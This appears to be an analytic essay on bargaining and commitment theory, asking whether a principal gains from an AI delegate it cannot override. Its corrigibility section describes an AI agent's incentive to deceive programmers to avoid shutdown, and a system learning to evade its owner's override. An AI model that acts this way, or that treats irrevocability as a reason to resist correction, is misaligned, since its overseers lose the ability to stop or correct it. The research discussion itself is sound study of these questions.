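# Why a principal might want an AI agent that it cannot override

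## Commitment, delegates and the power to correct them

A principal is a person, firm or state on whose behalf someone else acts. The one who acts, whether a human or an AI system, is the principal's delegate. Companies send buyers to negotiate prices, and governments send envoys to negotiate treaties. In most such arrangements the principal keeps an override, which is some power to stop, reverse or redirect the delegate after it has started work. An override is useful because delegates make mistakes and circumstances change. But it also gives a counterpart who knows about it a reason to hold out and wait for the principal to call the delegate back.

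Bargaining theory, from the 1950s on, explains what a party can gain by giving up options that it would later want, which can be a reason for a principal to give up its override. Since 2015, AI safety researchers have studied how to build AI systems that people can keep correcting, a property they call corrigibility, and their work favors keeping the override.

### The power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the first idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows this but would accept a good deal less. Nothing fixes the price between those two amounts. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would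 cost him over $21,000 in total, so he will not pay it, and he can prove this by showing the seller the contract. Because the buyer has made paying more worse for himself, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

Commitment means giving up some of one's own later options in order to change what others do now. It works only if the other side sees the commitment and it holds. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house, and notes that the bet might not hold. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, adding that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. A commitment can therefore fail if anyone with the power to undo it can be persuaded to do so.

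Much of the essay's evidence consists of thought experiments and familiar cases, such as union leaders who stir up their members until the leaders can no longer settle for less. In a later recollection, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling wrote that he had seen the idea at work throughout five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. But he conceded in the original essay that an observer can seldom tell deliberate use of the tactic from intuitive or accidental use.

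### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two players each choose whether to hold to a demand or yield. In each cell, the first number is the first player's payoff and the second is the second player's.

| | Second yields | Second holds |
|---|---|---|
| **First yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **First holds** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player most wants to hold firm while the other yields. The worst outcome for both is a collision, in which both hold firm and neither can give way.

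The standard tool for such games is the Nash equilibrium. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, defines it as a prediction of what each player will do in which each player's strategy is their best response to the others' predicted strategies. The players could not all believe any other prediction, because at least one would have a reason to depart from it. "Both yield" is not an equilibrium, since either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by holding. "Both hold" is not one either, since either player could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by yielding. The two outcomes in which one player holds and the other yields are both equilibria.

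There is a third equilibrium, in which the players choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds. Holding then brings 5(1 − *p*) on average, and yielding brings 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, which is 3 − 2*p*. A player will leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal:

5 − 5*p* = 3 − 2*p*, so *p* = 2/3.

Each player therefore holds two times in three and expects a payoff of 3 − 4/3 = 5/3, well short of the 3 that each would get if both yielded. Both hold, and so collide, in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of all plays. Exactly one holds in another 4/9, and both yield in the remaining 1/9. These figures depend on the payoffs in this table. If a collision were worse for the players, each would hold less often.

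Myerson analyses a similar game, in which two people may each claim an asset that lies near them both. He interprets the random equilibrium as unsettled ownership and the other two equilibria as ownership by one player or the other. Custom or an accepted arbitrator's decision can move the players from unsettled to settled ownership. A player can also do this by commitment, without anyone else's agreement.

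Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, the book that reprints the essay, describes a commitment as a visible and irreversible cut in some of one's own payoffs. If the first player in the table arranges to lose 2 whenever she yields, her payoffs for yielding drop from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1. Holding is now better for her whatever the second player does. He can see this, so he yields and gets 1 rather than hold and get 0. She collects 5 where she might have expected 5/3, and never incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect.

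### Why an announcement is not enough

A player can't easily get the same result by talking. If she says "I will hold", she only names one of the two settled equilibria, and her rival can just as easily name the other. To decide between them, she would have to add that she will hold even if he does. That is hard to believe, because once he has held, she gets 0 if she holds too and 1 if she doesn't.

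Schelling pointed out that someone who threatens mutual harm doesn't want to carry out the threat, either before or after the event it is meant to prevent. Once that event has happened, carrying out the threat would harm them and bring no benefit. A threat or promise is credible when the other side believes that its maker will want to fulfil it when the time comes, or will have no choice.

Promises have the same problem, as an example from Myerson shows. Two players meet twice in a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, though both do better if both are friendly than if both are aggressive. One promises to be friendly in the second round if the other is friendly in the first. The other player would gain 30 from that promise being kept and give up only 20 to earn it. But by the second round, the player who made the promise gains nothing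 by keeping it and can get an extra 20 by breaking it. The other player foresees this, so the deal fails and both are worse off. Schelling illustrated the point with a corporation's "right" to be sued, since a firm that nobody can sue will have trouble borrowing money. He also noted that a threat works only if the person threatened cannot release the one who made it, whereas a promise can still work when its recipient has that power.

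He advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat. Once a threat has failed, both parties want to escape the consequences and will use any loophole they can find. A loophole that the other side can see beforehand, such as a principal's power to override its delegate, weakens the threat from the start.

### Delegates who will not relent

One remedy is to hand the decision to somebody else, which Schelling said can help in two ways. The delegate may have instructions that are hard or impossible to change, as when a board authorises a buyer to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Or the delegate may have its own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a small claim more convincingly than a private driver can, because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later cases.

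In the book, Schelling took the second possibility further. He observed that extortionists employ thugs and that a government may conspicuously give authority to a commander known for his temper, because such people will do things their employer would be reluctant to do. It can therefore be rational to choose an irrational agent. The extreme case is a machine that retaliates without any human decision.

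He supported this with a small game. A rival moves left or right, and the principal then answers up or down. The payoffs, with the principal's first, are (5, 3) for left and up, (0, 4) for left and down, (0, 2) for right and up, and (1, 5) for right and down. If the principal chooses for herself, she will answer left with up and right with down. The rival can foresee this, so he goes right to get 5 instead of 3, and the principal gets 1. Now suppose she irreversibly gives her move to an agent who earns more from up than from down, whichever way the rival moves. The rival would then get 3 from going left and 2 from going right, so he goes left and the principal gets 5. Even if she pays the agent's fee of 2, she keeps 3.

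The result depends on the principal handing over the move irreversibly. If she could take the move back after the rival had gone right, she would want to, since down would then bring her 1 and up nothing. The rival would expect this, so the agent's preferences would make no difference. A stubborn delegate whom the principal can dismiss at any moment therefore gives her no more commitment than she has on her own.

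### Corrigibility

AI safety researchers have the opposite worry, that the principal will need to intervene and be unable to. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list four minimum conditions. The system must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, which includes building new agents only if they are corrigible too.

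They give two reasons for wanting this. The first is that people are unlikely to specify complicated goals correctly at the first attempt. Automated search already finds solutions that satisfy the literal wording of a task in ways nobody foresaw. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator used the tracks of a circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

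The second reason concerns incentives. An agent will usually achieve more of its current goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to resist any change, even if it understands that its makers intended a different goal. Soares and colleagues conclude that we should expect a sufficiently capable agent of this type to resist correction by default. They consider the problem serious enough to justify abandoning a project that fails to produce corrigible agents.

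Adding an off switch does not solve the problem. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that earns one kind of reward while it runs and another for shutting down when someone presses a button. Suppose, for example, that running is worth 10 to the agent and that its programmers will press the button with probability 1/2. Deceiving them would cut that probability to 1/10 but reduce the value of running to 9. If shutdown is worth *c*, honesty brings 5 + 0.5*c* and deception brings 8.1 + 0.1*c*, so the agent does better by deceiving whenever *c* is below 7.75. If *c* is too high, the agent gains by getting itself switched off, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. A balanced value removes both incentives in this simple case, but Soares and colleagues found no design that met all of their requirements in their 2015 paper.

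In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that earlier proposals only partially satisfy the 2015 conditions. He offers a design that ranks deference, access to the switch, truthfulness and low impact above the task. The proofs cover a formal model and don't establish whether training can reliably instil this ranking. Nayebi also shows that corrigibility and good results are logically independent. An agent can accept every correction and still do harm if the people in charge fail to stop it when they should.

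Corrigibility is a disposition of the agent, whereas an override is a power of the principal. To override a capable AI delegate, the principal needs a channel through which to intervene, and the delegate must not obstruct it. A firm might deliberately give up the channel to a perfectly docile system, or keep the channel to a system that has learned to evade it. In the second case the firm has lost its override without choosing to, and it may not gain a bargaining advantage, since its counterparts may not know about the loss.

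### Four powers, and who holds them

"Override" covers several powers, and a principal can give up one while keeping the rest. Soares and colleagues distinguish altering a system from turning it off, and Nayebi (2026) lists correction, shutdown and modification. In Nayebi's earlier paper, a variant of the off-switch game lets the agent propose an action and wait for a person to allow it. The principal can also revoke a delegate's authority to bind it in negotiations with outsiders, a power closer to the law of agency than to engineering.

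| Power | What the principal can do | What it cannot do if it gives up this power alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoing one action | Block a particular offer, payment or reply | Stop that step while leaving the delegate in place |
| Withdrawing authority | End the delegate's right to act in its name | Disown what a running delegate agrees to |
| Changing goals | Give new instructions, or retrain the system | Turn the delegate to a different purpose |
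| Switching off | Halt the system | Stop it from running, even after disowning it |

A delegate is irrevocable if the principal cannot withdraw its authority, and uncorrectable if the principal cannot change its goals or behaviour. A delegate can have one property without the other. For example, a firm may be able to dismiss a system that it cannot retrain, or may have signed away the right to dismiss a system whose instructions it can still rewrite.

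The powers also substitute for one another, so giving up only one may not persuade anyone. A principal without a veto can get much the same effect by switching the delegate off before it acts. How much that helps depends on what happens when nobody acts. In the game of chicken, if silence counts as yielding, the off switch alone can undo a commitment to hold. If the demand stands until somebody withdraws it, switching off the delegate leaves the demand in force and the principal still headed for a collision.

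Whichever power the principal gives up, the duration matters. Schelling's board of directors is out of reach for months, but the buyer needs it to be unreachable only until the seller decides. A bank vault's time lock similarly stops a robber at night but lets the staff open the vault in the morning. Giving up the power permanently adds nothing in a negotiation that ends this week, and it leaves the principal exposed to every error the delegate makes afterwards.

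A principal who gives up control may still leave others able to override the agent. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. The sign protects the driver because a robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot open the door, but someone else may be able to open it. This matters more with AI delegates, because the user who instructs the system, the firm that deploys it and the developer that trained it may each be able to override it. A user may truthfully say that she cannot recall her agent even though the firm can suspend it and the developer can retrain it. Her counterpart can then bypass her and negotiate with whoever can still release her, as the seller of the house could.

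## How a principal gains from an agent it cannot override

Suppose that only one side in the game of chicken has a delegate. The delegate will hold whatever happens, its principal cannot call it back, and the rival knows all this. The rival therefore yields, and the principal gets 5. If neither side had a delegate and both left the choice to chance, she could expect only 5/3.

She gains 10/3 compared with that unsettled case. If the rival would have yielded anyway, perhaps because custom favored her, the delegate adds nothing. If custom favored him, she would have got 1, so the delegate gains her 4. The rival gets 1 instead of the 5/3 he would get in the unsettled case. But together they get 6 instead of 10/3, because they avoid the collisions that would otherwise happen in four plays out of nine.

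### What an override does to the gain

Now suppose the principal can override the delegate after the rival has made an irreversible move. If he has yielded, she leaves the delegate alone and gets 5. If he has held, she gets 0 from a collision if she leaves the delegate alone and 1 if she overrides it and yields, so she overrides it. The rival can work this out beforehand. He expects 5 from holding and 1 from yielding, so he holds, and the principal gets 1.

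| Arrangement | What the rival does | Principal gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegate, choice left to chance | Holds two times in three | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Delegate that must hold, no override | Yields | 5 | 1 |
| Delegate told to hold, override kept | Holds | 1 | 5 |

With the override, she does worse than if she had sent no delegate. Because she can reconsider, she moves last, and in chicken the last player to move must give way to a rival who has already held firm. If she had to decide on the override without seeing the rival's move, she would still lose the advantage, because they would be back in the original game, where she could expect 5/3.

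The same reasoning applies to other games. Whatever the rival does, a principal with a free and reliable override gets the response she likes best at that point, because she can replace any other response her delegate chooses. The rival therefore faces the same responses from the delegate as he would from the principal herself, and has no reason to treat the delegate differently. A delegate gives its principal a commitment only if, after some move by the rival, it would do something that she would want to undo but cannot. The rival must also know that she cannot undo it, since a secret contract with the delegate would not affect his choice.

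### Skill, speed and the size of the threat

A skilled delegate can be worth having even if the principal can override it. It may judge the rival's limits better than she would, or find a trade that neither side had thought of. Her power to override does not put these gains at risk, because she has no wish to reverse them. But the delegate's skill does not make it any more believable that she will accept a collision.

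Making a threat more frightening does not help if the other side knows it won't be carried out. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a corrupt policeman who catches a thief with a million stolen dollars and threatens to report him unless he pays a bribe. If the policeman reports him, the thief loses the money and may go to prison, but the policeman gets nothing. So the thief can ignore the threat, and if both are equally patient, they settle on half a million. A longer prison sentence would not change the bribe, because the policeman would still rather take half a million than nothing. He could demand more if he had first handed the decision to an agent who would report the thief unless he paid the larger amount, and whom the policeman could not overrule.

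A delegate's speed helps its principal to commit only when the matter becomes final before she can react. In that case she no longer has an override for that decision, whether or not she meant to give it up. If she can reverse the delegate's announcement a minute later, the delegate has not really moved first, even if it announced within a millisecond that it would hold firm.

Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, model skill and commitment together. A seller hires a delegate to sell a single good, without knowing how much the buyer would pay. The delegate learns this when he meets the buyer. His contract is public, nobody can renegotiate it, and it pays him a commission only on the part of the price above a set minimum. Suppose he and the buyer evenly split the difference between the minimum and the buyer's valuation. If the buyer values the good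 at 100 and there is no minimum, the price is 50. With a minimum of 40, they split the remaining 60 and the price is 70. With a minimum of 110, there is no sale, even though the seller would have wanted one.

The seller has to weigh the higher price against the lost sales. In one numerical example, Cai and Cont find that her expected payoff is more than 65% higher than if she ignored the strategic value of the contract. But the delegate and the buyer fail to reach a deal 39% of the time, and about 16% of the possible gain from trade is lost. They suggest that American car dealers do something similar. Dealers base a salesman's commission on the car's invoice price, which is usually above what they paid, so the salesman has no reason to sell below the invoice price.

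The delegate in this model can also improve his bargaining, for instance by finding out more about his customers. Cai and Cont find that this effort and the minimum price are substitutes in the limited sense that a seller who sets a higher minimum gives her delegate weaker incentives, so he makes less effort. A skilled delegate gets a better price even if the seller can overrule him at any time, but a minimum price would achieve nothing if she could waive it whenever a buyer refused to pay that much.

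### Threats and promises

In chicken, the principal gains because the rival concedes. She can also gain because someone is willing to trust her. Suppose a supplier is deciding whether to ship goods on credit. If he doesn't, he and the principal each get 1. If he ships and she pays in full, each gets 3. If he ships and she finds an excuse not to pay, she gets 5 and he gets 0.

Once the goods have arrived, the principal does better by not paying. The supplier foresees this and doesn't ship, so both get 1. If she gives the payment to a delegate that will pay on delivery and that she cannot stop, he ships and both get 3. If she can still stop the payment, she will want to, so the supplier again expects 0 from shipping. The override makes the promise unconvincing, as it did the threat, but the supplier gains when it is removed, whereas the rival in chicken may lose.

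Threats and promises also differ in when the principal will regret having given up the override. After a threat, she regrets it only if the rival does not back down, because if the threat works, the delegate never has to carry it out. After a promise, she regrets it when everything has gone to plan, because the goods are in her warehouse and she could get 5 instead of 3 by breaking the promise. A delegate that makes promises must therefore resist its principal in deal after deal, while one that makes threats must do so only when a threat fails.

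A promise, unlike a threat, can stay credible when its recipient has the power to cancel it, because the recipient wants it kept. The principal could therefore keep an override that works only with the supplier's consent. The supplier would refuse if the principal wanted to cheat him, but would probably agree if the agent had started paying the wrong account.

Two laboratory experiments suggest that binding promises work well in practice. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) reviews both. In an experiment by Andreoni, sellers could bind themselves to a guarantee that let a dissatisfied buyer cancel the deal and get his money back. Most sellers learned over time to offer it, and it significantly raised the combined earnings of buyers and sellers. In an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters, a "peasant" decided how much to invest and a "dictator" decided how much of the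 return to tax. Efficiency was twice as high when the dictator had to set the tax before the investment as when he set it afterwards. The dictators couldn't choose when to set the tax, though, so this experiment doesn't show whether they would have bound themselves.

### Overrides that are costly to use

So far the principal could either override the delegate without penalty or not override it at all. She may instead face a penalty for overriding, such as a forfeited deposit, a long delay or public embarrassment. In the game of chicken, overriding the delegate saves her 1 if the rival holds, so only a penalty above 1 will stop her. When the parties are dividing a sum of money, the effect of the penalty is more gradual.

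*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) analyses two parties who divide a cake of size 1. Each announces the share it wants and can later accept less at a cost. If the demands add up to more than the cake, the outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division with the largest product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. Muthoo shows that, under certain assumptions about the costs, the game has a single equilibrium, in which a party's share rises with its own marginal cost of backing down.

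A simple case shows why. Suppose that the principal loses *k*₁ for each unit by which her share falls short of her demand, and that the rival loses *k*₂. Let their demands, *z*₁ and *z*₂, just use up the cake. If the principal asks for slightly more, the bargaining solution has to decide who gives way. Moving a sliver of cake from the rival to her raises her payoff by 1 + *k*₁ per unit, because she gets more cake and backs down by less. It lowers his payoff by 1 + *k*₂ per unit. The product of their gains goes up as long as (1 + *k*₁)/*z*₁ is larger than (1 + *k*₂)/*z*₂, and in that case the higher demand succeeds. The same holds for the rival with the signs reversed, so neither can gain by asking for more only if the two ratios are equal:

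*z*₁/*z*₂ = (1 + *k*₁)/(1 + *k*₂), so *z*₁ = (1 + *k*₁)/(2 + *k*₁ + *k*₂).

If the rival can back down at almost no cost, the principal gets about 1/2 when she can do so too. Her share rises to 2/3 when her cost of backing down is 1, to 4/5 when it is 3, and to 10/11 when it is 9. Neither party incurs these costs in equilibrium, because their demands are compatible and neither has to back down. If the principal and the rival both have a cost of 3, the principal again gets half.

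The result does not depend on the Nash bargaining solution. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, replaces it with a final stage in which parties with incompatible demands each choose whether to stick to their own demand or accept the other's offer and bear the cost of backing down. If both stick, they get nothing. This game has a range of equilibria instead of one. If each party's cost is 1, the principal's share can lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. If the principal's cost rises to 3 while the rival's stays at 1, the range becomes 3/5 to 4/5.

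Dutta also finds a reason for a strongly committed party not to demand everything. The more the principal demands, the further the rival would have to back down, and the greater the penalty he would suffer for doing so. An extreme demand can therefore strengthen the rival's commitment until he prefers no deal to backing down.

A government that makes a public demand before a negotiation may be strengthening its position by making it harder to back down. Muthoo compares an unelected government, which would lose almost nothing by backing down from a territorial claim, with a minority government in a strong democracy, which would lose much more. He expects the democratic government to get the better deal. By the same logic, the owner of an AI delegate could keep the override and still gain some bargaining power, if using it would cause the owner a large enough loss and the rival knew this. Both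 Muthoo's model and Dutta's assume that each party knows how much the other would lose by backing down.

### Giving the delegate different goals

A principal can also change how others behave by giving her delegate goals that differ from her own. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who use software agents to play the same game many times, as advertisers do in online auctions. Each user tells her agent her costs or valuations once, and the agent then learns from experience which actions work best. Judged by what the user reported, the agent does about as well over many rounds as if it had always played the single best action. They show that a user can often gain by misreporting to her own agent.

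In one example, two firms each use an agent to choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit. If both firms report this cost to their agents, each agent ends up producing 1/6. But if one firm reports a cost of only 3/8, its agent produces more, which lowers the price. The other agent learns that it now does better by producing less.

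| Reported costs | Quantities produced | True profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

The firm that misreports gets the same result as if it had committed to its quantity first and let its competitor respond, which economists call Stackelberg leadership. The last row of the table shows the equilibrium when both firms choose their reports strategically. Each then earns less than if both had told the truth. The same happens when competing firms both appoint aggressive managers.

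Kolumbus and Nisan prove a more general result for games in which one player has a dominant strategy, meaning an action that is best for her whatever the other does. If she would do better as a Stackelberg leader than in the ordinary equilibrium, she has a reason to misreport to her agent, provided the agent accepts a wide enough range of values. In one such game, a user who would earn 2 by telling the truth can get close to 3 by misreporting, and the other user, who then misreports too, also does better than if both had told the truth. In games similar to matching pennies, where what helps one player hurts the other, either user can gain by being the only one to misreport, but if both choose their reports strategically, they get exactly the payoffs they would have got by telling the truth.

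A user who misreports keeps all her powers, unlike one who gives up an override. In the model, her report is fixed for the whole run, but in practice she could often change it and might be tempted to. Once the competitor's agent has settled on producing 1/8, the firm that reported a cost of 3/8 could raise its true profit from 8/256 to 9/256 by cutting its output to 3/16. But if it corrected its report, the other agent would gradually expand again, and each firm's profit would drift back to 1/36. The firm therefore has a reason to keep the false report even though nothing forces it to.

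The other side also doesn't need to know or believe anything about the user's powers, because its agent adapts to what it observes over many rounds. Misreporting therefore cannot replace an irrevocable delegate in a single confrontation, where the rival has no time to learn and must predict what will happen if he holds firm. If he knows that the principal can still step in, he will base that prediction on her goals, not the delegate's.

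### Whether people take the chance to commit

These models assume that people will see the advantage in giving up a power. Poulsen tested this with 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 15 rounds, player A demanded a share of 100 points, and then player B made a demand. If the two demands totaled 100 or less, both players got what they demanded. Otherwise, both got nothing. Players kept their roles but had a randomly chosen partner each round.

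B is in a weak position if he sees A's demand before making his own. If A asks for 80, B can do no better than ask for 20, and A knows it. In one version of the game, B could irrevocably choose not to see A's demand, and A learned of this choice before making the demand. Since B could not then adjust to a large demand, Poulsen expected the players to split the points equally. This game has no delegate, but B, like a principal who removes an override, gives up the power to respond after seeing what the other side has done.

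At first, over 60% of the B players in this version chose to see the demand, but the proportion fell steadily to below 15% by the last rounds. Those who chose not to see it earned 46.3 points on average, compared with 31.2 for those who chose to see it. A demanded 49.6 points on average when B could not see the demand and 63.3 when he could. Choosing not to see the demand also prevented quarrels, because B players who saw a greedy demand sometimes asked for too much out of spite. The players got 92.4% of the available points when B had chosen not to see the demand and 77.1% when he had chosen to see it.

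In another version, B made the same irrevocable choice but A was not told what it was. A players demanded about 60 on average. B players who had chosen not to see the demand earned only 21.4 points, while those who had chosen to see it earned 33.7. On average, 82% of B players chose to see it. So people learned to commit themselves when the other side could see it, and mostly avoided doing so when it would have been useless. Poulsen attributes the slow start in the version where A could see B's choice to a habit of thinking that more information is always better.

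This is good evidence that people can learn the logic, but the conditions were favourable. Poulsen offered the players a commitment that was free and could not fail, so they did not have to invent one or persuade anyone that it was real. The commitment also brought B only an equal split, which the A players seem not to have resented. They asked for more than half in just 5 of the 382 cases where B had committed himself.

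People may be more reluctant to use a commitment that would give them most of the money. Poulsen describes a delegation experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy based on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Responders who could hire a delegate under a visible, fixed contract got 48.8% of the money, compared with 39.2% for responders without a delegate. None of them paid the delegate only for bringing back the largest possible share, which would have let them demand far more.

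Proposers in the same experiment also gained from using delegates, although in theory they did not need them. Fershtman and Gneezy's explanation is that responders were less willing to reject a low offer when doing so would also cost the delegate his pay. Responders might have less sympathy for an AI delegate, which has no wages to lose.

Research on artificial agents gives some support to the idea of delegation as commitment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when they played through a programmed agent. The review's explanation is that people who delegate cannot change course mid-game, so they have less room to react emotionally to the other players. The review adds that delegation can also make people more selfish or more willing to cheat.

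But many people don't want to hand over the decision. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on negotiations between several parties, 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and only 19% preferred one that acted for them, even though the latter produced the largest gains. Participants may have been willing to give up some gains for a sense of control. They may also not have known how good the AI was, since the instructions deliberately left this out.

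## What the other side must see and believe

A principal who removes an override changes her rival's choice only if he learns that she has removed it. A delegate that she can call back looks the same from outside as one that she can't. The Soviet Union kept secret its semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation, Perimeter, so the system could not deter anyone who had not heard of it.

In the game of chicken, suppose the rival thinks there is a probability *q* that the override is gone. If he yields, he gets 1. If he holds, he gets 0 when the override is gone and 5 when it is still there, because the principal will then call off her delegate. He therefore gets 5(1 − *q*) on average by holding, so he yields only if *q* is above 4/5 and may hold even if he thinks she has probably bound herself.

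The principal's own payoffs explain why he should be suspicious.

| | Rival yields | Rival holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Override removed** | 5 | 0 |
| **Override secretly kept** | 5 | 1 |

The principal does best to seem bound while keeping an override that she claims not to have, called a retained override. It does her no harm if the rival yields, and it lets her avoid a collision if he holds. The rival can work this out too, so her word alone will not bring *q* anywhere near 4/5.

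People do falsely claim to have delegated a decision when nobody can check. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an ultimatum game in which the proposer could let a third party decide the split. The proposer could send the responder a message about who had decided, but the responder could not verify it. Proposers made significant use of "false delegation", deciding for themselves while claiming to have handed the decision over. They may have wanted someone to blame more than a way to commit themselves, but a principal who keeps an override has the same opportunity to lie.

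### Contracts that the rival cannot read

Economists first studied this problem with human delegates, whose pay determines how they behave. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that under standard conditions a contract can't commit the principal if outsiders can't see it, because the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with the delegate as without. The rival can't react to terms he hasn't seen, so the principal may as well choose terms that make the delegate respond to the rival's expected move as she would have herself. In chicken, for example, the players have the same three equilibria with a secret contract as without one.

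Katz's result holds only if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing the delegate, such as getting him to work hard. Katz thought this condition typically fails. When it does, terms that the principal adopts only to motivate the delegate or share risk with him may also commit the principal in dealings with outsiders. Something similar could happen with AI. If a rival knows that a firm has no staff on duty at night because staff are expensive, the rival has a reason to believe that nobody will step in before morning, even if the firm has said nothing about its agent.

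A rival may also learn something simply from facing a delegate. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates this with an ultimatum game. The proposer makes either a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and her $5. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. If she played for herself, she would accept $1, so he would make the low offer.

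Now suppose she can hire a delegate for a fee of $0.50, plus another $0.50 to arrange the contract. A tough contract pays the delegate for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, and a weak contract pays him for accepting any offer. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract. He makes the high offer if he thinks there is at least a 4/5 chance that the contract is tough, the same threshold as in chicken.

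The game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody, because the proposer would suspect any delegate of having a weak contract. In the other, she hires a delegate, usually a tough one, and gets the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok argue that only the second kind is reasonable. Hiring a weak delegate would leave her with nothing, because he would accept $1 on her behalf and cost her $1. She could have kept the dollar by accepting it herself. So if she has paid for a delegate, the proposer should conclude that the delegate is tough. They prove a similar result for a broad class of games in which players move in turn, if the cost of hiring is low enough. They credit Katz, and Fershtman and Kalai (1997), with earlier examples in which unobserved delegation could change the outcome.

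This argument applies poorly to AI delegates. The proposer can draw his conclusion only because the responder has no other reason to pay for a delegate. Firms use AI agents because they are fast, cheap and often skilled, so a rival who meets one learns little about whether its owner can overrule it. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that nobody can change the contract once the game begins. Their proposer has to guess the delegate's instructions but doesn't have to worry that they will change after he makes his offer.

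Experimental evidence also counts against the optimistic conclusion. *Strategic delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports the ultimatum experiment that Poulsen reviewed, in which a delegate with a visible contract raised the responder's share. When the proposer could not observe the delegation, the responder's share fell, because proposers thought her delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. They evidently assumed the delegate was weak, contrary to what Koçkesen and Ok consider reasonable.

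Proposers, who had no use for a commitment, also gained from delegates, whether using one was optional or mandatory. Some of the responders' gain from a visible contract may therefore not have come from commitment. The hidden-contract treatment is more informative about belief, because responders in it also had delegates but did worse.

Even a credible commitment may bring less than the theory predicts. In Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), responders could bind themselves before an offer arrived, which gave them the same incentives as a proposer in an ultimatum game. The responders used this power, but made less aggressive demands than proposers usually do.

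### Changing the contract in secret

Suppose the responder shows the proposer her delegate's tough contract, and the proposer makes the low offer of $1 anyway. If the delegate follows the contract and rejects the offer, he earns a $0.50 fee, and the responder gets nothing and owes him that fee. She could instead offer him $0.75 to accept. He would earn $0.25 more, and she would keep $0.25 of the dollar instead of losing $0.50. Both prefer the change, so a proposer who expects them to make it will ignore the contract he has seen.

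Secret renegotiation is therefore a kind of override that the principal can use only with the delegate's consent. The remedy is a renegotiation-proof contract, which its parties will not later agree to change (Dewatripont, *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, 1988). Private information can help protect a contract, because parties who do not know each other's stakes may fail to agree on a change that would suit both.

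A principal must at least persuade a human delegate to accept new instructions. The owner of an ordinary AI system can rewrite its instructions without paying it or getting its agreement, even after the rival has moved. Seeing the AI's current instructions therefore gives the rival even less assurance than seeing a signed contract with a human delegate.

### Evidence that may be wrong

The cases so far assume that the rival sees a commitment either perfectly or not at all. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears when the rival has a slight chance of misperceiving the commitment. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this in a game with the following payoffs, in German marks. The participants saw neutral labels instead of the ones used here.

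| | Second mover gives way | Second mover resists |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover presses** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **First mover holds back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The first mover earns more by holding back, whatever the second mover does. Like removing an override, pressing helps her only by changing what the second mover does. If he sees her choice perfectly, he gives way when she presses and resists when she holds back, so she presses and gets 4.80 instead of 3.20.

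Now suppose he gets a report of her choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If he is certain she will press, he will give way even after a report that she held back, because he will assume it is mistaken. But then she can hold back and collect 6.40. So he cannot be certain she will press, and the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is the one where she holds back and he resists.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomize. Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium that comes close to the original first-mover outcome when the noise is small. By Huck and Müller's formulas, with 1% noise she presses 99% of the time. He gives way whenever she is reported to have pressed, and 49% of the time when she is reported to have held back. Her expected payoff is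 about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. With 10% noise, it is still 4.60.

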